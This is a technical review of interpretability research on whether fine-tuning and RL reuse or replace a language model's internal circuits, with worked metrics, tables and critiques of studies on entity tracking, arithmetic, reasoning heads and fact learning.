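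The experiment is much weaker evidence of where the improvement is located. The patched heads came from the larger circuits and included 56 value fetchers from Goat and 60 from FLoat, compared with 40 in Llama's circuit. The full recovery therefore doesn't show that the original heads account for the improvement, and the ablation results suggest that they account for less than half of it.

A more serious problem is that value fetchers write the answer itself. If arithmetic training had built an entirely new mechanism in Goat's earlier layers, but the value fetchers still delivered the result, their output would contain "apple", and patching it into Llama would make Llama answer "apple". We should therefore expect nearly full recovery whether fine-tuning improved the value fetchers, improved something before them, or replaced everything before them.

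Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that what a patch carries can change sharply from one layer to the next. They patched the last word's residual stream from one prompt into another. Up to a certain layer, the patch carried information for finding an object, which failed if the object was missing from the new prompt. One layer later, the patch carried the object itself, and the model output it even though it appeared nowhere in the new prompt.

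The position-transmitter result is more useful because transmitters pass on a position, which Llama's own value fetchers still have to turn into an object. The gain shows that Goat produces a better position signal and that Llama can use it. It doesn't show whether the transmitters improved or merely received better input. A more direct test would copy the fine-tuned *weights* of the 72 original heads into Llama and have Llama compute the answer.

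### Later accounts of the circuit

Later work supports the four-stage outline but complicates most of its details. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026), which shares several authors with the original study, retested Llama's 40 value fetchers on 500 prompts. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half the cases, and one did so in just 2%. The paper also translated each head's output directly into words. For five heads, the top word was a wrong object from the prompt more than half the time.

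The grouping does, however, reflect real similarities between heads. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, reasoning that heads with the same job should be interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean that heads resemble their own group more than the others, the original grouping scored 0.17 and random groupings averaged −0.24. The groups are still loose, and "value fetcher" describes some of the heads in that group poorly.

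The claim that the model retrieves objects by position needs a bigger revision, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three mechanisms working together in nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model can look up the second pair in the list. It can also use the word "pie" to find the name paired with it (the lexical mechanism) or follow a pointer that leads straight to "Ann" (the reflexive mechanism).

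With 20 groups of words in the list, position controlled the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the predictions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Position alone reached 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every candidate as equally likely. Position is more reliable in short lists, so it probably matters more with seven boxes than with 20. Arithmetic training could still have raised accuracy either by sharpening the position signal or by shifting the balance between the mechanisms. Nobody has yet compared that balance in Llama and Goat.

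In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same four groups of heads in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B. When they added instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", the models handled the new object with a similar four-stage circuit, but its two earliest groups shared few heads with the matching groups in the circuit for the original list. Even so, in CodeLlama, the structure readers from one circuit could replace those of the other better than any other group could. Different heads can evidently do the same job, so the count of base heads that recur after fine-tuning, 54 of 72, may understate how much of the mechanism survived.

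Removing objects works differently. The models attach a tag to the removed object that suppresses it in every box, whichever box the instruction named. When the instruction was to remove a hat from Box 0 but the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama wrongly treated the hat as gone from Box 3 in 84% of cases. The original prompts could not expose this weakness because nothing moves in them. A circuit that explains the models' behavior on those prompts well is one that looks things up in a list, which is only part of tracking a changing situation.

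*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) extended the approach to prompts that swap the contents of two boxes. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of 672 heads had an accuracy of 0.89, against 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random heads. The model appears to leave the original list as it is and apply the swap only when it looks up the answer. Oh and Demberg used path patching to choose the heads independently of the 2024 circuit, but they used the roles from that circuit to help interpret them, so the two studies' agreement about those roles isn't fully independent.

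Some behavioural evidence also suggests that base models can already track entities. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that instruction tuning improved tracking when models had to write out an answer, but not when researchers compared the probabilities of possible answers. This would fit instruction tuning improving how models use the ability rather than the ability itself, but it doesn't show which heads are involved.

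None of these later circuit studies compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, so the before-and-after result still rests on one lookup task and two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data. This shows that fine-tuning can improve a skill mainly by using mechanisms the base model already had, but not how often it does. Llama-7B was also a favourable case because it already gave the right answer 66% of the time, so there was a working circuit to find.

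## Circuits for tasks the base model does well or badly

The dispute over whether fine-tuning reveals abilities or confers them is mostly about tasks the base model fails. The finding that fine-tuning reuses old circuits therefore matters less if it holds only for tasks the base model can already do fairly well, like the boxes task. In later studies of both kinds of task, circuits seem to change more when the base model is weak, but they also change a good deal when it has nothing left to learn.

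### A task GPT-2 could already do

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on indirect object identification. For example, the model should complete "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca".

Other researchers had already worked out the circuit by hand. Some heads detect that "Mark" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads use this to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "Mark", and the name movers copy "Rebecca" to the output. A few negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over if the main ones fail.

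Chhabra and colleagues measured the model's performance by its logit difference, its raw score for "Rebecca" minus its raw score for "Mark". They trained it on 6,360 such sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and searched for the circuit again at several points.

| Epochs | Full model | Circuit found at that point | Part due to newly added heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 3.09 | – |
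| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the score of the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model. By that score, the original circuit accounts for about 78% of the gain after three epochs and 99% after 100. On the boxes task, Llama's original heads accounted for less than half of the gain.

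Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification. The original heads performed their functions more strongly, and some new heads began performing the same functions. One backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Even the negative name movers grew stronger, which is odd because the training rewards the right name. When the researchers patched attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the original model's score rose too.

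They then trained the model on corrupted data. In one dataset every sentence ended with the wrong name from the prompt ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"), and within five epochs the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied "Mark", and the negative name movers had switched to suppressing it. A second dataset ended each sentence with a random name that wasn't in the prompt. After three epochs the right name still scored highest, but several unrelated names scored almost as high, and the name movers had stopped copying. Training on a third dataset, which replaced the second "Mark" with a random name, had no significant effect on the circuit.

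In the two cases that did damage, most of the change was in heads that already belonged to the circuit. Retraining on the correct sentences brought back a similar circuit, with some extra heads and a faithfulness of 95 to 96%. Chhabra and colleagues describe this as the model recovering its original mechanism. They may be right, but the correct sentences would teach any model the task, so the result needs a control model that never had the skill, like the one Jain and colleagues used in reverse fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues found the same pattern of amplification, local damage and recovery when the task was to complete a range of years with a later year.

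Further training doesn't always make a model rely more on its circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo model through pretraining and measured how much it relied on its circuit for the same names task. The score was 50 to 70% for most of the run, then dropped to between 9 and 13% after a final stage of training on curated text.

### Arithmetic that the base model mostly gets wrong

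In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that studies like these start from tasks the model can already do. GPT-2 gets about 98% of the names prompts right before any fine-tuning. A logit difference of 3.55 already means odds of roughly 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, so most of the gain in the table above is extra confidence in answers the model already got right.

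They instead chose five kinds of arithmetic and worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with addition and subtraction split by the size of the numbers.

| Task | Before | After LoRA (rank 32) | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract, up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Add or subtract, up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
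| Add or subtract, up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% | 63.6% |
| Multiply or divide | 39.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Continue a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Evaluate a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

These gains are much larger than those on the boxes task. But the task that Wang and colleagues analyse in most detail is addition and subtraction up to 100, where Pythia was right nearly half the time, not very far below Llama's 66%.

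To find circuits at the start and at ten later checkpoints, they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. Patching every edge separately would take far too long in a model this size, so the method estimates the effect of each patch from gradients. It needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one, such as the same sum with plus changed to minus. The score of an edge E is

ΔL(E) ≈ | (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(eₖ) |, with k running from 1 to m.

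Here e_clean and e_corr are the edge's activations on the two prompts, and L is the loss. The points eₖ lie on the line between the two activations, and ∇L(eₖ) is the slope of the loss at each point. The formula multiplies the change in activation by the average slope.

The averaging matters because the slope at a single point can misrepresent a patch's effect. Suppose the activation goes from 0 to 1, and the loss stays flat up to 0.5 and then climbs with a slope of 2. The true effect of the patch is 1, but the slope at the starting point is 0, so a method that used only that slope would discard the edge. With m = 5, the setting Wang and colleagues used, the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, and the estimate is 1.2.

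An edge that carries the same activation on both prompts scores zero, whatever it does. If the corrupted prompt changes only the operator, the search can't detect an edge that just passes along the first number. The circuit for addition and subtraction is therefore biased towards the parts of the model that respond to the operator.

Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges at each checkpoint and measured how fast the circuit was changing with

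Δ_S = (1/n) Σₜ (Δsₜ / S₀) × 100%.

Δsₜ is the number of edges that enter or leave the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, S₀ is the number of edges in the first circuit, and n is the number of intervals between checkpoints. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 300, 200 and 100 of them change over three intervals, the rate is 20%. The same formula works for nodes.

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. For addition and subtraction, most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, the new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The other tasks drew more on the later layers. Changes became smaller as accuracy levelled off. Edges changed faster than nodes with three kinds of lightweight fine-tuning, with training of all the weights, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

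### A new circuit, or old parts with new wiring?

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, and they contrast this with the small additions that Prakash and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues reported. This conclusion depends on defining a mechanism by its connections. Someone who defines it by its components could interpret the same data as reuse, since most of the nodes were in the circuit before fine-tuning.

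The ratio of two or three is weaker evidence than it looks, because a node counts as part of the circuit as long as one of its edges does. A node with 20 edges can lose 19 of them and still count as unchanged. On this measure, edges will therefore nearly always seem to change more than nodes. The rate also adds up every change along the way, so an edge that drops out and later returns counts twice, even if the circuit ends up the same. A useful baseline would be the number of edges that differ when researchers repeat the search on one unchanged model with different prompts.

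Counting shared nodes isn't a good alternative, because a circuit can have nearly all the right nodes and still fail because it lacks the right connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which introduced EAP-IG, used an older version of the method to build a circuit for the names task. That circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made circuit, but its faithfulness was 0%.

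Two further experiments suggest that the edge changes are more than noise. In the first, Wang and colleagues gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most. This reached 92.2% on number sequences, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random and 83.4% for ordinary LoRA with slightly more trainable parameters. They also used different learning rates for the chosen layers, so the extra capacity may not explain all of the gain over ordinary LoRA. The changes apparently mark places where the model needs to learn something.

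The second experiment is closer to the f(g(x)) problem. Pythia solved only 0.9% of two-step calculations such as (61 − 45) × 45, and LoRA raised this to as much as 64.7%. The researchers merged the circuits for the two separate operations and compared the merged circuit with the one for two-step calculations. The two circuits shared 69 of their top 100 edges and 470 of their top 1,000. This looks like reuse of edges as well as nodes, on a task that the base model almost always failed. But even the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 51 of their top 100 edges, so much of the overlap may come from processing similar prompts and outputting a number.

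These findings don't settle whether the function stayed the same. Chhabra and colleagues found that individual heads had recognisable functions before and after training on correct sentences. Wang and colleagues tracked which edges mattered but not what the heads computed. Pythia might have started with an unreliable procedure for adding that training made reliable, or training might have built a new procedure from the same heads.

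### Faithful circuits for wrong answers

Before fine-tuning, Pythia got most of its arithmetic wrong, but its circuits were already highly faithful. Faithfulness was 77.5% for addition and subtraction up to 100 and above 80% for the other four tasks. It seems strange that a model could have a faithful circuit for a task it fails.

The explanation is in the definition:

Faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%,

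where F(M) is the full model's score and F(C) is the circuit's. Wang and colleagues base the score on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula compares the circuit with the model and never with the correct answer. If Pythia answers 17 to "7 + 12" and the circuit alone also answers 17, the circuit is perfectly faithful. Chhabra and colleagues used a logit difference in favour of the *right* name, so a faithful circuit in their study also had to favour that name about as strongly as the full model did.

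The early circuits reflect something the model learned in pretraining. When Wang and colleagues altered a growing share of the prompts and searched again, they found much the same edges in the pretrained model, but far less consistently in a network with random weights. Pythia clearly had a stable way of handling these prompts, though it could have been a poor method of adding or just a tendency to produce a number of plausible size.

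A mechanistic criterion therefore requires more than finding a faithful circuit in the base model. A better test would find the circuit that produces the 46.9% of sums Pythia got right, then check whether the same circuit handles the rest after fine-tuning. It would also need to rule out lucky guesses and memorised sums.

### Failing only in one format

A base model can also fail because of how researchers ask the question. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B". Although this is a bias rather than a skill, it raises the same question about where a behaviour comes from.

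Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in a chat format, so the hint could change few correct answers. In plain text, the base models often followed the hint. Fine-tuning the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, made it follow the hint in chats at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they produced without the hint reversed 54 to 73% of the switched answers, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The researchers had picked the eight heads in a different fine-tuned version of Llama.

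They also ran a version of the weight-copying test that the boxes study lacks. They copied the base model's query and output weights, which help determine where a head looks and what it writes, into the relevant heads of a fine-tuned model. The model gave in about as often as before, so the difference between the two models wasn't in those weights and most plausibly came from the signals reaching the heads. This is good evidence that fine-tuning reused an existing circuit in a format where the base model had seemed to lack the behaviour, although the circuit mattered much less outside multiple-choice questions.

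The final RL stage then strengthened the habit, increasing the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two model families, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after RL. This moved the effect of hints in each checkpoint 61 to 73% of the way to its level in the other, so most of the change lay in how those layers route information between words.

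### Whether RL disturbs circuits less than SFT

RL tends to damage a model's other abilities less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task drift from the base model's, and that RL favours solutions with little drift. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) looked for an explanation in the model's circuits.

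They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, on science questions. To find each circuit, they learned a mask over the attention heads, much as Prakash and colleagues did when they tested what information heads carry.

| Model | Heads in circuit (of 576) | Share of original circuit kept | Share expected by chance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
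| Original | 297 | – | – | 1.02 |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% | 46% | 1.04 |
| After RL | about 296 | 68% | 51% | 1.12 |

The chance column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the circuit sizes. A random set of 265 heads out of 576 would include about 46% of any other set. SFT's 52% is therefore barely above chance, while RL's 68% is clearly above it. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that SFT lost more of the original circuit as its score on the new task rose, and that RL lost it more slowly.

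The researchers argue that RL preserves circuits and SFT overwrites them. This is hard to accept as it stands because, by their description, the RL run started from the SFT model, so RL can't simply have preserved heads that SFT had already dropped. Either RL brought some of them back, as they suggest, or the search finds somewhat different heads each time. The circuits also come from chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so they don't directly show what happened to the circuits behind the older abilities that SFT damaged.

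In Rojas Nunez and colleagues' study, the RL model forgot less even though its outputs on the older tasks had drifted further from the original model's. This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, but they measured drift on the new task. The Rojas Nunez study covers a single model, and a circuit that includes half of all heads isn't very selective.

### Does a weak start mean a new circuit?

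The studies of names, boxes and arithmetic differ in much more than how well the base model did the task. Chhabra and colleagues traced heads by hand, while Wang and colleagues counted edges automatically. A fair comparison would apply the same method to tasks the base model does well and tasks it does badly.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, come closest to this. They followed circuits through SFT in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, measuring how much patching each edge affected the output and adding up the changes over all edges:

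CD = Σ | I_after(edge) − I_before(edge) |.

This "circuit distance" was smaller for tasks the model had mastered and larger for those it hadn't, as we would expect if reuse depends on competence. But the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed drastically even though the model started above 85% accuracy, and large changes occurred even when initial accuracy was 100%. In the paper's examples, the distance was also two to three times as large for connections among attention components as for MLP layers.

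That last result is evidence against treating rewiring as a sign of a new capability, because the model had no accuracy left to gain. Some of the distance may come from amplification, since strengthening every edge in an old circuit also increases the measured distance. But amplification can't explain all of it, because other components replaced many of the most important ones in the "he" or "she" circuit.

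Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict the fine-tuned circuit before the fine-tuning took place. They first ran a tiny trial, with 1% of the training data and 1% of the normal learning rate, to see which way the weights would move. They then extrapolated each component's importance:

E_after ≈ E_before + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

E is a component's estimated effect on the answer, θ is the base model's weights, and Δθ is the change in those weights during the trial run. S is how fast E changes as the weights change, and K sets how many times further the real training will go than the trial run. The formula averages S at the start and end of the weight change, then multiplies that average by the size of the change.

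On four tasks, including the names task and the choice between "he" and "she", the 50 most important components in the base Mistral-7B included only 18 to 24% of the fully fine-tuned model's top 50. The prediction raised this to between 28 and 36%. With more than 2,000 components in the model, two random lists of 50 would share about one component, so even the base model's overlap is far above chance. The low overlap also exaggerates how much changed, because the top ten components carried nearly 90% of the estimated effect and the other 40 had little influence.

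The best value of K depended on how well the base model could already do the task. On tasks it did fairly well, K worked best between 0 and 10. On true-or-false logic and arithmetic, where its accuracy was near zero, any value from 10 to 80 worked. Chen, Zhu and Wang infer that a low starting score means the mechanism is incomplete and that completing it requires a larger change in the weights.

The prediction doesn't show that the mechanism already existed in the base model. Even for the most important components, the term for their existing effect was at least ten times smaller than the term for the expected change. Nearly all the information came from the direction of training, which depends on the new data as well as the old weights, and which even a network with random weights has.

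## Cases where training produces new mechanisms

Researchers have reported new mechanisms in models trained to reason at length, converted to a different way of generating text, taught new facts, or rewarded for combining skills. The evidence is strongest for facts, because the base model could not already have contained them. It is weakest for the attention heads said to "emerge" when a model is trained to reason.

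### Heads that join reasoning circuits

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned for mathematics. They compared it with a model of the same size distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They also trained the base model further, using either SFT on worked solutions or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an RL method that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

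The researchers used edge attribution patching to find each model's circuit for problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. They repeated the search every 100 training steps. They counted a head as emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not the base model's. The base circuit had 56 heads. Distillation produced 32 emergent heads, SFT produced 34, and GRPO produced 19 or 20, depending on the training data.

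About half of the SFT heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most of them stayed. Under GRPO, heads kept joining and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues infer that distillation and SFT steadily add new pathways for reasoning, whereas GRPO mostly re-optimises pathways the model already has. The contrast was less clear in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO also added many heads after step 500.

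Fine-tuning doesn't add heads to a transformer, though. An emergent head enters the circuit when at least one of its edges rises into the 5,000 with the largest estimated effect. An edge that moved from 5,100th place to 4,900th could bring in a head that was doing almost exactly what it did before.

The prompts differed as well. To find each model's circuit, Park and colleagues used text that began the way the model begins its own answers, such as "To determine the molecular" for the base model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning models. Different heads may have mattered just because the text was different. In Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning users can switch on or off in the prompt, the circuit included many more heads with reasoning off than with reasoning on. The weights were the same both times, so training can't explain the extra heads.

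To check whether emergent heads matter, the researchers zeroed the outputs of about five to ten of them in the distilled models. For comparison, they did the same to heads found only in the base model's circuit. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AMC is an easier mathematics competition.

| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
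| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | base-only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | base-only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

Removing the emergent heads lowered the small model's scores on all four tests, but removing the base-only heads lowered its GPQA and AMC scores more. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 7B model gained four problems, while the small model lost one. Either change could be noise. Removing the 7B model's base-only heads raised its score by the same amount, so the emergent heads don't stand out there either. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads are unimportant for reasoning, or even interfere with it.

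Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that SFT creates new reasoning heads. They zeroed the heads that emerged under SFT in what appears, from its starting scores, to be the base model. Its score fell from 13.3 to 0 on AIME 2024 and from 56.0 to 0.1 on MATH, another set of mathematics problems. Either the base model already depended on these heads before SFT, or zeroing them breaks the model regardless of what they do. A gentler ablation, which replaced each head's output with an average, didn't distinguish emergent heads from base heads. In a small pilot on the 1.5B distilled model, removing either group cut the AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

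To show that a head's function is new, researchers would need to run the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and establish what the head does in each, as Prakash and colleagues did for the groups of heads in the boxes circuit. Researchers could then give the base model's version of the head the inputs it receives in the fine-tuned model. If it still produced the wrong output, and if putting its old weights into the fine-tuned model cut accuracy far more than doing the same with random heads, then training must have changed what the head computes. If the old weights worked just as well, the head could already do the job before fine-tuning, and only its inputs had changed. Gupta and colleagues got roughly this result when they copied old weights into the heads that respond to hints.

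### From next-word prediction to diffusion

A more drastic kind of fine-tuning changes how a model generates text. An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two autoregressive models with the diffusion models that other researchers had made from them: Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B.

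In two of the four tasks, the answer follows from the preceding text. These are the names task from the GPT-2 study and a task in which the model supplies a year later than the one in the prompt. The other two tasks depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 6 × (8 − 4) = 24. In infilling, it has to supply a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

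For each model, Kong and colleagues kept the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effect and calculated the circuit's average depth:

depth = Σ (l × A_l) / Σ A_l,

where A_l is the total importance of the components in layer l. The table shows this depth before and after conversion, along with the approximate number of edges that the two models shared, which follows from the paper's overlap scores. Models of this size have around a million possible edges or more, so two random sets of 1,000 would share only about one.

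| Task | Original model | Shared edges | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

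On the names task, an important part of the old circuit survived. Ablating the edges that Qwen and Dream shared cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of random edges outside the shared set left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, almost all of the most important edges were different, and the computation had moved to much earlier layers. Ablating the top components in layers 2 to 8 cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while control ablations left it at 89.4%.

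Kong and colleagues conclude that old circuits survive where the answer follows from the preceding text and are replaced where it depends on the whole sequence. The two remaining tasks fit this less well. Qwen and Dream shared more edges on infilling than on the names task, so only the shift in depth puts infilling in the same group as Countdown. That shift may depend on how many steps Dream takes to fill in the phrase. With three steps, as in the main comparison, the average depth was 3.8. With two or four, it was about 10.6, which is a smaller shift than on the year task.

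Countdown is therefore the one convincing case of a replaced circuit. However, the analysis covered only problems that both models had solved. Qwen could already solve these, so Dream's new mechanism didn't create the ability. Dream does solve more of the Countdown problems overall (47.7%, compared with Qwen's 23.6%), but the analysis left out those that only Dream solved. Conversion also changes the objective, the data and the words each layer can attend to, all at once, and ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to disturb a model this much.

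### New facts

A base model can't know an invented person's date of birth, so a model that learns it must store something new. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) generated facts about fictional people, such as their university and employer, and continued the pretraining of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on them. They searched successive checkpoints for the circuit that recalls these facts.

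The circuits recalled more facts as training went on, and they did consistently better on new facts about things the model already knew than on wholly new ones. To track how the circuits developed, Ou and colleagues turned each edge's importance into a share P(e) of the total and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e).

Entropy is lower when importance is concentrated in fewer edges. Four equally important edges give an entropy of 1.39, but if one edge has 97% of the importance and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. In every model, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the turning point between the first and seventh epochs. Ou and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the circuit forming and the slow phase as the model optimising a mostly settled circuit.

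They then tested how much the choice of edges mattered. In GPT-2 small, they fixed the set of edges from a given stage of training and measured how well those edges recalled facts as the weights changed. For every set, including the one from before training, recall stayed flat during the first phase and improved during the second. But the sets from after the turning point ended up 54% better on average than those from before it. The old edges could evidently carry some of the new facts once the weights had changed, but the new edges could carry more. However, the model knew none of the facts at the start, so the search had no successful recall to trace and may have picked poor edges.

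Ou and colleagues also tested circuits on facts that were more or less common than those used to find the circuits. The results suggested that the model recalls rare facts poorly because it represents them weakly, not because the circuit is inadequate. That would fit a general recall mechanism working on newly stored content.

A model can store a fact without being able to reason with it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) looks for a mechanistic explanation of this problem in fine-tuned models. The chained-fact experiments in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* showed one form of it, in which the old two-step circuit couldn't use new facts in its second step without much more training.

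### Skills that RL combines

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They assigned meaningless names like func_16 to 25 string operations, such as deleting the vowels. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each operation from its name alone. In a second stage, they trained it on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only correct final answers. They tested it on functions that hadn't appeared in the second stage.

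One comparison model received RL on single functions. Another had rejection fine-tuning on pairs, which means SFT on the model's own correct answers.

| Second stage | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Extra attempts widened the gap on hard problems. With five nested functions, a model trained with RL on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. The training also helped on Countdown, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of the task. That model's accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%.

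All of this evidence is behavioural, as Yuan and colleagues compared answers and types of mistake without examining the model's activations or circuits. On problems with three functions, more than half of the starting model's responses ignored the nesting altogether. After RL on pairs of functions, none of its responses did, and most of the remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly.

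These results don't require a new internal route from one function to the other, though one would explain them. The model writes out its reasoning, so it can write down the result of func_16 and then apply func_2 to that string as it would to any other. The mechanisms for both functions could stay unchanged. The change in the model's mistakes suggests that RL may only have taught it to keep going after the first function. The first stage used only single functions, so it may have taught the model to stop after one. A simple check would be to give the starting model the first half of an RL-trained model's written solution and see whether it can complete the rest.

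In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer from scratch, because a large pretrained model may already be able to combine steps. The training data were chains of single rewriting steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". RL then rewarded the model for reducing a string to the right letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. The model learned shortcuts such as replacing "bae" with "a" without writing the intermediate "bc". Before RL, it solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems this hard within 16 attempts.

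Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute RL's advantage over rejection fine-tuning to its use of failed answers. Suppose that n of G answers to a problem are correct, and that some feature, such as an invalid shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. GRPO makes the feature more likely if

k⁺/n > k⁻/(G − n)

and less likely if the inequality is reversed. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and trains on every step of the correct ones, including any invalid steps that happened to do no harm.

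Each shortcut in this small model is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised it. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits whose variable names kept changing. After RL, it correctly simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never demonstrated or required that shortcut. This is better evidence than nested string functions can provide, because the model skipped the intermediate result and must have done some of the combining internally. But Abdulsalam and colleagues examined only the models' outputs. Qwen may also have recognised familiar logical operations behind the meaningless tokens that stood for them and drawn on its pretraining knowledge.

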